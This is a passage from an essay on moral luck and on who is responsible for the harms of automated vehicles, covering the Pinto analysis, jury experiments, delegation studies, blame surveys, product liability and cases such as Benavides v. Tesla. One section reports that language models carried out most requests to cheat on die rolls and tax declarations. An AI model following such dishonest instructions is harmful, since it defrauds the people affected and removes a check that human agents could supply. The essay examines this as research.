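| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 3,600 | 0.0036 | 0.36% |
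| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A driver who used the setting for fifty years would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of ever killing anyone. Nearly all such drivers would go their whole lives wrongly believing that they had been perfectly safe. A company with ten million cars using the setting would see enough deaths to know that it was not perfectly safe, provided the company counted them.

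The company is more blameworthy than the driver because being careless about a million cars is worse than being careless about one, not because it is lucky less often. As with Simons's tunnel builders, repetition does not make the company a knowing killer. With a million cars, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies in the first year, but the company would still be as blameworthy as if somebody had died, because it was already careless when it released the setting. Its size makes it less likely to escape notice, but that does not make it more blameworthy.

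Scale also narrows the disagreement over moral luck. The two sides disagree sharply about the truck driver because what happens to him may have little to do with how great a risk he took. With ten million cars, there is about a 97% chance that between 4 and 17 people will die in a year, so the outcome roughly matches the risk. Judging the company by its results will therefore usually lead to a similar verdict to judging it by its decision. Even Moore thinks that people really want to exclude freakish luck from moral judgment, and these deaths are not freakish.

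The outcome also becomes much better evidence of carelessness. Suppose that one driver in ten is careless and that the others are a tenth as likely to kill someone. If all we know about a driver is that he killed someone this year, the chance that he is careless rises from 10% to 53%. If he killed nobody, it stays almost exactly 10%. Now suppose that one company in ten is careless in the same way, and that each company has ten million cars. If a company's cars kill ten people in a year, the chance that it is careless rises above 99.99%, and if they kill nobody, it falls to about 1 in 73,000. This calculation assumes that the extra risk always comes from carelessness. In practice, the number of deaths shows how dangerous a setting is, and we still have to ask whether its designers should have known.

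Lewis's lottery nearly disappears at this scale. If the penalty for each death is $10 million, a driver with the careless setting has an expected penalty of $10 a year and will almost certainly pay nothing. A company with ten million cars on the same setting should expect to pay $100 million a year and is almost certain to pay something. The expected penalty per car is the same, but the company's total is predictable enough to work as a fee. The company may decide that the fee is worth paying, but a prison sentence for the responsible manager would make that choice much less attractive.

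### The luck that remains for designers

Whether a small fleet kills anyone depends on luck almost as much as it does for a single driver. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had around 3,600 cars. At the invented risk in the table, a fleet of that size would go nearly 280 years, on average, before killing anyone. A firm testing a few dozen cars could be far more careless and still have no deaths on its record.

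Luck can still affect the outcome in a large fleet when the cars share software. Suppose a company skips a test for a rare fault, and there is a 1% chance that the fault is present and will kill a thousand people. The expected number of deaths is ten, the same as for ten million cars with the careless setting, but the company has a 99% chance of harming no one. If two companies skip the test and only one has the fault, they are like the two toymakers who did not test their paint. The company without the fault deserves as much blame as the other, although it is not responsible for any deaths.

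Circumstantial luck affects what designers know. One company's car may clip a traffic cone during a trial, revealing that it misjudges distances, while a rival whose car has the same flaw sees nothing unusual. If both release their cars unchanged, the first company is more blameworthy because only it ignored a warning, even if the rival would have ignored it too. Zimmerman would blame them equally. Companies can depend less on this kind of luck by testing more, so a company that saw no warning because it hardly tested its cars has a poor excuse.

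Luck also determines who faces the hard choices inside a company. An engineer who joins the braking team may give in to a manager who wants shorter journeys, while an equally timid colleague who works on the seats never faces that pressure. Most people would blame only the first engineer for the braking setting, and a company or a court would be hard to run on any other basis. Others can only guess what the colleague would have done, and they can't ask her to justify a choice she never made.

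The decision to launch at all may be the hardest to separate from its results. Nagel thinks that in some decisions under uncertainty, no choice guarantees that a person will escape reproach. One of his examples is Neville Chamberlain's signing of the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon after occupying the Sudetenland, Nagel writes, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but people would not remember his decision as a great moral disaster. A chief executive who puts driverless cars on the road early may seem far-sighted if they save thousands of lives and reckless if they do not. Enoch's example of the basketball coach suggests that it is better to judge her by whether the evidence at the time supported the launch. Nagel himself accepts that some acts are too risky for any result to justify, and a company that releases its cars without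 testing them properly cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody died.

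## Experiments on recorded choices and delegated choices

Outsiders who want to judge a decision by the evidence available at the time have to find out what the decision-makers knew. A written analysis is usually the best source, but a company that keeps one may give its opponents their best evidence against it. The Ford Pinto is the best-known example.

### The Pinto analysis

In 1972 a car ran into the back of a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died, and Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, suffered serious injuries. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish and deter. A court later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

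Much of the anger concerned a cost-benefit analysis, which W. Kip Viscusi (2015) describes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. Ford had estimated that a design change to prevent fuel fires would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137.5 million in total, and bring safety benefits worth $49.6 million. It valued each burn death at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded a dead person's estate. Ford had prepared the analysis because it expected a new federal regulation, and the analysis covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions like Grimshaw's. It still came up in court as a sign that Ford did not care about people's lives.

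The $200,000 plays the same role as H, the badness of hitting a cyclist, in the passing-distance formula. Ford expected that the change could prevent almost 200 burn deaths, so valuing each death at $1 million would have been enough to outweigh the cost. Viscusi thinks Ford's figure was far too low, because compensation mainly replaces a family's lost income. He prefers the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people demand to accept small risks. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure when he wrote.

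### What mock jurors punished

*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether jurors punish a company for the analysis itself. In the experiment, 489 adults eligible for jury service read different versions of a case about a car's electrical system. In the main versions, a safer design would have cost $400 per car, or $40 million in total, and would have prevented ten expected deaths. The company kept the old design. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up with another 206 people, reported in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002).

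| What the company did | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how earlier ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

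NHTSA, the road safety regulator, used the $3 million figure in its own analyses at the time. The median award against a company that followed the regulator's practice was therefore ten times the median award against a company that had done no analysis.

Viscusi hypothesizes that the company's figure served as an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates towards it. On this account, participants wanted to give the company a stronger reason to care about safety than it already had, so they felt they had to go above its figure. The medians are consistent with this, at 4.4 times the company's value of a life in one version and 3.3 times in the other. It is unclear whether an analysis makes punitive awards more common as well as larger. The abstract of the working-paper version reports that it does, while Viscusi's 2015 account reports no change.

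The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results but doubts Viscusi's suggestion that they reflect hindsight bias. Every participant knew that people had died, and Viscusi presents no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely than the others did. MacCoun suggests that the results may instead reflect a conflict between the values of risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice. If so, explaining the probabilities better would not change people's minds, and economists could not dismiss the awards as a reasoning error.

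The versions also differed in what the company knew. The company without an analysis thought there might be some risk but "did not believe it would be significant", whereas a company with an analysis had put a value on the lives it expected to lose. Most people think it is worse to accept deaths knowingly than to underestimate a risk, so part of the larger award may have been punishment for knowing about the risk. The version with the staff engineer's analysis also suggests this, because the median award was three times as large as with no analysis even though the company had not used the analysis to trade lives against money.

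It is also unclear whether the company that used the $3 million figure made the right choice. At $3 million each, ten lives come to $30 million, which is less than the $40 million cost of the safer design. But Viscusi puts economists' estimates from around that time at about $7 million a life, which makes ten lives worth $70 million. Participants who thought the company should have paid for the safer design had a good case, but that gives them no reason to be more lenient towards a company that made the same choice without calculating anything.

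These were individual answers to a written survey, whereas a real jury hears both sides and deliberates. MacCoun notes that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens. But MacCoun points to two studies that found hindsight bias in professional judges too.

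### Whether a record creates responsibility

Simons, who compared the two tunnel builders, argues that making a cost-benefit analysis is not in itself evidence of culpability. A company with a large fleet ought to estimate how many people it will injure. If making the estimate increased the company's blameworthiness, the company would deserve more blame for doing what care requires.

The content of an analysis can still be evidence of why a company made its choice. Suppose three companies all set the gap for passing cyclists at one metre. Company A calculates that a wider gap would injure two people in oncoming cars for every cyclist it spared. Company B calculates that a wider gap would prevent ten injuries a year at almost no risk to anyone else, but keeps one metre because lawsuits will cost less than slower journeys. Company C does no analysis. A's analysis is a good defence, while B's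 reveals a bad reason that might have stayed hidden. C deserves blame for not examining the risks. Punishing companies simply for having an analysis would mean treating A more harshly than C.

The record in these cases reveals responsibility but does not create it. Doing the calculation can change a company's responsibility, because the company may learn something it did not know. Once B learns that it could prevent ten injuries, it can no longer plead ignorance. But a manager who learned the same thing by telephone and wrote nothing down would be just as responsible for what she did next.

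This may explain part of the impression that automation moves responsibility to designers. Drivers who squeeze past cyclists also trade someone else's safety for time, but they don't write down how much risk they will impose to save a given amount of time. When an engineer types a passing distance into a table, the trade becomes visible, and people can easily assume that no one made it before because no one had recorded it.

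Blaming companies for their records also gives them a reason not to study safety risks. Viscusi suspects that this happened at General Motors, which in 2014 recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch. The company discouraged staff from using the word "defect". Employees spoke of the "GM nod", when everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done, knowing that nobody would do it. A 315-page report that the company commissioned mentions no safety study of the switch. A recall would have cost about $100 million, while the 13 deaths that GM acknowledged come to $118 million at $9.1 million each, so even a rough calculation would have favoured a recall. Viscusi admits that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused the company's silence.

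Viscusi's remedy is legal protection for companies that follow the government's method and use its value of a statistical life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it separately. A company that rejected a feature the analysis had shown to be worth its cost would get no protection. This would reduce the incentive to avoid doing the analysis, but it would also let a company withhold from a trial the reasons that an injured person is entitled to ask for. Viscusi also suggests that companies file their analyses with the Department of Transportation, which could review them. This fits better with answerability, provided that the people at risk can read the analyses.

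Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make a broader case for explicit choices in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. A manager who turns down a job applicant can hide her reason and may not fully know it herself. When an algorithm turns an applicant down, investigators can examine the data and the outcome its designers trained it to predict, and can run it again with different inputs. They can also see how much of one goal the firm is giving up for another, and ask the firm to change the balance. This depends on the firm keeping the materials and letting investigators see them.

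Ford's $200,000 figure supports their argument. Because Ford wrote it down, critics could say what was wrong with it and work out what a better figure would imply.

A company that fears such criticism can avoid stating the trade-off by training its cars on examples or giving them a broad goal. Experiments can test whether people behave worse when they can delegate in this way.

### Programming in advance

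Some evidence suggests that programming a machine beforehand makes people more considerate. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied social dilemmas between a traveller's own interest, such as comfort, and a collective interest, such as the environment. These resemble the dilemma Gogoll and Müller describe for selfish car settings. Participants cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle to make the choice than when they made it as drivers. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

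De Melo and colleagues think that programming makes the immediate rewards of selfishness less salient, so people think more about wider goals. They also found that participants' own experience influenced how they programmed their vehicles. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar effect in a different game, in which a group must together contribute enough to avoid a probable loss. Groups cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. The form of delegation also differed, so this is related evidence and not a replication.

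If the effect is real, a programmed policy is more than a driver's choice made in advance, because the same person chooses differently when programming a car than when driving it. This gives some support to Nyholm and Smids's view that planning is a distinct kind of decision. Engineers at a carmaker might not show the same effect. The volunteers programmed vehicles to act for them, whereas engineers program cars for customers who pay for short and comfortable journeys. A manager who sees average journey times every week is constantly reminded of the short-term reward.

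### Giving a machine a vague goal

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. The real rolls added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

Their first study randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four conditions of about 150 each. One group reported the rolls themselves. The second group gave a machine an explicit rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". The third group trained a machine by choosing among three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or always six. The fourth group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people went through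 the same conditions but could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were very similar.

| How participants reported | Honest participants, both studies |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The rules correspond to a written policy and the examples to a learned one, while the dial resembles the objective that designers give a system before training. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to face what she is doing, unlike someone who turns a dial towards profit. The researchers had not expected people who wrote rules to cheat so much more than people who reported for themselves. Delegation therefore seems to have encouraged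 some dishonesty even when participants had to spell it out.

The design of the dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in the size of the reported rolls, but careless use of the dial would have raised those too. The number of dishonest options cannot be the whole explanation, because three-quarters of participants wrote the honest set of rules even though it was only one of 46,656 possible sets. But unlike a list of rules, a dial makes it easy to settle somewhere in the middle.

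The participants had less of an excuse than the manufacturer of Matthias's lift, who could not predict what it would do. In a separate check, most people correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set of examples would behave. Those who picked the dishonest examples therefore probably knew roughly what they would get, and they were free to pick the honest ones. They met both the control and knowledge conditions, so the vague instruction spared them some discomfort but did not make them less blameworthy. The same is true of a manager who asks for the shortest possible journeys and never mentions cyclists, but expects training to produce close passes.

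The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether they go to a machine or a human. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a fourth study, participants reported income, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted humans to declare.

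The recipients of the instructions differed far more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Still, when people replace an employee with a machine, they may remove someone who could have refused. A clerk who agrees to falsify a tax return shares the blame with the manager who asked for it, but if machines cannot deserve blame, a manager who uses one instead has nobody to share it with.

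The die task is not quite a value choice, since honesty was plainly required and the experimenters bore the cost. The tax task comes closer, because participants could keep money that would otherwise have gone to a charity. It is still reasonable to infer that a company will find it easier to favour its own customers at other people's expense if nobody there has to write the trade-off down. One remedy would be to require designers, before they release a trained car, to measure and sign off the distance it actually leaves. They would then be in a similar position to the participants who had to write rules.

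### Whom people blame after a crash

People who delegate may hope that others will blame the machine, but whether they do depends on what went wrong. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal crashes to Americans recruited online, who rated on 100-point scales how much each party was to blame and how much it had caused the death. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them.

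In the first study, with 786 participants, each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, the second driver was rated 81 to 87, whether human or machine. In other cases, both drivers made a mistake because the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. A machine that shared control with a person was then rated 15 to 24 points lower than the person. Its rating was only 53 or 57, while two machines that made the same mistakes together were rated about 68 each.

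The second study, with 779 participants, repeated the shared-control cases and added cars with a single driver. The middle columns below show its ratings for cases in which the car hit a pedestrian it could have avoided without hurting anyone. The last two columns come from a third study, in which 973 people read about dilemmas. In the cases shown, the car stayed on course and killed five pedestrians when it could have swerved and killed one. "Industry" combines ratings of the car and its company and, in the third study, its programmer.

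| Who was driving | Mistake: person | Mistake: industry | Dilemma: person | Dilemma: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76 | 36 | 38 | 31 |
| Person, with machine as backup | 73 | 49 | 39 | 37 |
| Machine, with person as backup | 70 | 60 | 42 | 37 |
| Machine alone | 33 | 76 | 19 | 36 |

Awad and colleagues do not know why a machine gets less blame than a person when both make the same mistake. Participants rated the two as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine do not seem to explain it. The pattern resembles Elish's moral crumple zones. After the fatal Tesla Autopilot crash of 2016, in which neither the car nor the driver braked, press reports repeated an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and colleagues worry that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers in such cases.

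The dilemma columns are more relevant to value choices, and they show a different pattern from the mistake case. When a machine does all the driving and makes a mistake, the person's rating falls by about 40 points and the industry's rises by about as much, so blame seems to shift from the person to the industry. In the dilemma, the person's rating falls by 19 points but the industry's rises by only about 5. Participants largely excused the occupant without holding the maker much more responsible than the maker of an ordinary car. They also gave the makers of a driverless car about the same rating as a human driver who made the same choice (36 and 38), which doesn't support Lin's claim that programming the response beforehand makes the killing worse.

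This does not show a responsibility gap in dilemmas. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, and many participants may have thought that staying on course was not wrong.

The blame people assign does not show who deserves it. Participants gave the industry a rating of 36 when a person driving an ordinary car failed to avoid a pedestrian, although nothing in the story suggested that the car was at fault. They gave 33 to the occupant of a fully driverless car, who had made no mistake. Such ratings can help predict how the public or a jury will react, but to decide whether either party deserved blame, we still have to ask what it controlled and what it knew.

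A small German survey suggests that in dilemmas, people's judgments of moral responsibility depend more on the choice than on who or what makes it. In *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 2)*, Bauer (2025) reports that two students, Frederike Lüttich and Jule Rüterbories, asked 420 people about a car that could either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill the person inside. Some 58% held a human driver morally responsible, and 44% held a self-driving car responsible. The outcome made a much larger difference, with 70% holding the driver or the car responsible when the pedestrian died and 34% when the person inside died. The survey did not ask about the manufacturer, so people who excused the car may still have blamed the company that built it.

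### Asking a bail program for its reasons

Blame is only one form of responsibility, and people can treat a machine like a human in one respect but not another. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight kinds of responsibility in decisions about bail, which is release before trial. They used the records of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges received risk scores from a program called COMPAS. In one study, 200 participants considered either a program or a human judge advising the court. In the other, 194 considered either a program or a judge making the decision. Each participant read eight cases and rated statements about responsibility from −3 to 3.

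Participants thought humans had more authority and skill than programs, and more of a duty to protect defendants' rights or prevent new crimes. These differences were statistically clear, though some were only about 0.2 points. Participants rated humans and programs similarly for causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. They gave humans 0.46 points more praise, so they were readier to treat a program like a person when it did badly than when it did well.

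For both humans and programs, participants agreed most with the statement that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its decisions. Agreement was 0.17 points higher for human advisers than for programs that advised, but did not differ significantly between humans and programs that made the decisions. Lima and colleagues conclude that programs used for such decisions need to be explainable. But a program can at most show how it arrived at a score, and the score does not determine who should go free.

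Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn the program's ten-point scores into bail decisions. The researchers treated 1 to 5 as "grant bail" and 6 to 10 as "deny bail". Lowering the cut-off by one point would keep more people in jail who would never have committed another crime, in order to stop some who would. The survey did not mention anyone who had chosen the cut-off, so participants who wanted a justification could demand it only from the program or the judge.

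## How product liability divides responsibility

A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at her phone can expect a claim for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and harming someone as a result. The case concerns what one person did over a few seconds, and her insurer usually pays. If software was driving, there was no distracted driver, and the most obvious party for the cyclist to claim against is the manufacturer. The cyclist then has to show that something was wrong with the car, such as that the manufacturer programmed it to leave too small a gap.

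According to Safe Autonomy, a blog on automated vehicle safety, a finding of driver error tends to affect only the people in one crash, while a product defect claim could affect an entire fleet. A defect is also harder to prove than driver error. In Florida, for example, proving a design defect requires expert testimony, and for a cyclist with a broken wrist, the experts may cost more than she could recover in damages.

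### What makes a design defective

Strict liability means having to pay for harm even if one took reasonable care. *Driven to Safety* (2017), by the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, favours a broad version for driverless cars, in which a victim would need to prove only what happened and that the defendant was responsible for it. Ordinary product liability is narrower. The victim need not show that anyone at the company was careless, but she must show that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous and that this caused her injury. In a 2025 order in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida notes that a manufacturer does not insure the public against every foreseeable accident and need not sell the safest design possible.

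Florida courts use two tests of a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

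The first test works badly for passing distances. Few buyers have any expectation about how many centimetres their car leaves a cyclist, and the cyclist isn't the consumer. Because the test depends on what buyers expect, it could even favour a car that protects them by putting the cyclist at greater risk.

The risk-utility test is more useful here. Suppose a company's cars pass cyclists 100 million times a year, leaving a gap of one metre, and the cyclist's lawyers propose a wider gap. In the invented figures below, a collision with a cyclist does $500,000 of harm, a collision with an oncoming car does $800,000, and an hour of delay costs $20.

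| Gap | Cyclists hit | Oncoming cars hit | Hours of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 30 | 4 | 0 | $18.2 million |
| 1.3 m | 12 | 7 | 14,000 | $11.9 million |
| 1.6 m | 9 | 12 | 83,000 | $15.8 million |

A gap of 1.3 metres saves $6.3 million a year compared with a gap of one metre. If changing the software costs much less than that, the one-metre setting probably fails the test. A cyclist hit by a car that leaves 1.3 metres would have a weaker case, because widening the gap to 1.6 metres spares three cyclists but adds five collisions with oncoming cars and considerable delay.

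That verdict depends on valuing each collision with a cyclist at $500,000. If the value is more than about $1.8 million, 1.6 metres becomes the best setting. To apply the test, the court therefore has to make the same value choice the company faced, usually with an injured person in the courtroom.

### Judging the fleet or paying for every crash

The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argued in 2017 that courts should judge the design of automated cars by the record of the whole fleet, because automation in effect replaces many individual drivers with one, the operating system that controls every car. If that system works as its maker intended and a crash still happens, the circumstances of the crash are weak evidence of whether the design was reasonably safe, and the fleet's overall record is much better evidence. Geistfeld proposes that a maker should meet its duty of safe design if premarket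 testing shows that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

The maker would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk. It could do so by telling them what a year's insurance would cost, because insurers would base the premium on the fleet's record. The maker would still be liable for faulty hardware, programming errors and, with some qualification, hacking.

If human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that it is at least twice as safe. A fleet that killed people at exactly half the human rate would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have a 5% chance of causing none. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate would take four and a half years to cover 600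 million. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a maker could show a reduction in injuries sooner.

An overall safety record can also hide an unfair division of risk. Geistfeld partly addresses this by keeping a separate negligence claim against makers who fail to treat consumers and bystanders equally. The maker of a car that protected its passengers no matter how much it endangered pedestrians would be open to that claim, however good the car's overall record. But cyclists and people in oncoming cars are both bystanders, so requiring equal treatment of consumers and bystanders does not settle how much room a car should give each of them.

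Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, propose compensating people without searching for a defect. They compare automated vehicles with industrialisation, when workplace injuries strained the courts so much that employers and workers eventually agreed to a separate compensation system. They expect cars, not drivers, to cause most accidents, and they think current manufacturer liability rules will become extremely hard to apply. Under their scheme, which they summarise in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, makers of highly automated vehicles would pay into a fund that compensates people for bodily injuries under a single federal law.

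Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars* argues that existing tort and contract law can handle nearly all the questions that driverless cars raise, and warns against broad new liability statutes.

In the cyclist example, both rules give the company a reason to choose a 1.3-metre gap. If it has to pay for every collision, it pays $18.2 million a year with a one-metre gap, $11.6 million with 1.3 metres and $14.1 million with 1.6 metres. If it pays only for defective designs, it can avoid liability by choosing 1.3 metres. The company makes the same choice and deserves the same moral assessment under either rule, but it pays $11.6 million a year under the first and nothing under the second. Makers would probably recover much of that cost through higher prices, which would make the fund resemble Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's levy on users.

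### The rolling stop

Regulators can act before anyone gets hurt. In October 2020 Tesla released driver-assistance software that could take a car through an all-way stop without stopping. Many human drivers do the same when a junction looks empty. Hill (2022), in *Tesla recalls 54000 models with FSD Beta for rolling stop functionality*, reports that the software did this only if seven conditions were met, and at no more than 5.6 mph. Tesla had no reports of crashes or injuries from it.

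Tesla nevertheless recalled the cars in January 2022. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists 53,822 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* explains that a software update removed the function, so nobody had to bring a car to a garage.

A mechanical fault such as a bad brake may affect one car in a thousand, but the figure here was 100% because every car with this software was programmed with the same rule for breaking the law. Someone had also chosen the seven conditions and the top speed, and so had decided how much extra risk at a junction to accept for a few seconds' convenience.

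The recall enforced a forward-looking duty to change the policy, which the company could carry out without admitting that it deserved blame. It did not establish that rolling through an empty junction at walking pace is morally wrong, and it did not require anyone to pay compensation, because there were no victims.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important American verdict so far concerns a car that was only partly automated. In April 2019 George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that helps with steering and speed but requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

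McGee was at fault in several ways. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he had pressed the accelerator to go well above the 45 mph limit and was using Autopilot on a road it was not intended for. Autopilot locked out drivers who ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, but they could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had triggered 23 lockouts in three months, including one on that journey.

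The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have done more to prevent this kind of driving. Their experts criticised the company for letting drivers turn on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and for judging drivers' attention by pressure on the steering wheel. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, one of Tesla's experts admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads but chose not to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had already recommended such a restriction. Tesla replied that it had met industry standards and that its critics were really complaining that Autopilot did not stop drivers from being irresponsible. The judge treated compliance with those standards as evidence of a sound design, but not as proof.

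Tesla also argued that McGee alone caused the crash. The judge rejected this argument before trial, because an injury can have several legal causes and a defect need not be the main one. There was evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much, and McGee testified that he had expected it to avoid the collision.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and Tesla's share at $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

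Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

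One argument on appeal directly concerns a value choice. The plaintiffs said that the car should have braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that such a system would also brake more often for hazards that were not there, and a car behind might then run into it. Like the cyclist's gap, this is a trade-off between people beside the road and people following. The brief argues that manufacturers weigh such trade-offs carefully and that their choices should not be judged unsafe in hindsight. This defence works only for real trade-offs, so it has less force against the complaint about unsuitable roads. Keeping Autopilot off those roads would have been somewhat less convenient for customers, without obviously endangering anyone else.

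The jury's percentages don't show how responsibility for that choice divides. McGee was responsible for looking for his phone at 62 mph. Tesla was responsible for deciding where drivers could use Autopilot and how easily they could get it back after a lockout. The law required jurors to express these different decisions as shares of responsibility for a single crash, even though Tesla's affected every owner of the system.

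### The test driver and the company

Criminal law divided responsibility even more unevenly after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. According to *Are programmers in or 'out of' control* (Bo, 2022), the National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both Uber and Rafaela Vasquez, who was supervising the car. The authorities dropped their criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019 and charged Vasquez in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

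Bo regards the case as typical of a tendency to hold users responsible rather than programmers. One explanation is that criminal law normally looks for an individual whose act caused the harm and who had a guilty state of mind. A programmer acts long before the crash and far from it. The error may also lie in training data that another company mislabelled, which the programmer perhaps could not have foreseen. Bo would ask whether the programmer could understand and anticipate the risk, and whether guarding against it was part of the job. On this approach, distance in time would not excuse a programmer who knew that the software often failed to recognise pedestrians.

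Even so, the person in the seat is much easier to prosecute. A video may show where she was looking, whereas prosecutors pursuing the company have to reconstruct months of decisions by many people. The outcome in Arizona is therefore weak evidence that Vasquez deserved more blame than Uber's managers, but it does show how difficulty of proof can produce the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

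### New rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain has changed the law partly to avoid this result. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car (the "user-in-charge") is generally not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. She can still be guilty of other offences, such as driving without insurance, and she loses the protection if she fails to take over in time after a proper request from the car. Each authorised car must have a company that answers to the regulator for how it drives. If that company gives false or incomplete safety information, it commits a crime, and its senior managers can be guilty too. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

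The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is demanding because it excludes drunk or reckless drivers from the comparison. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

Compensation in Britain follows an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was liable. Victims are paid relatively quickly because the companies can settle any dispute about the software afterwards.

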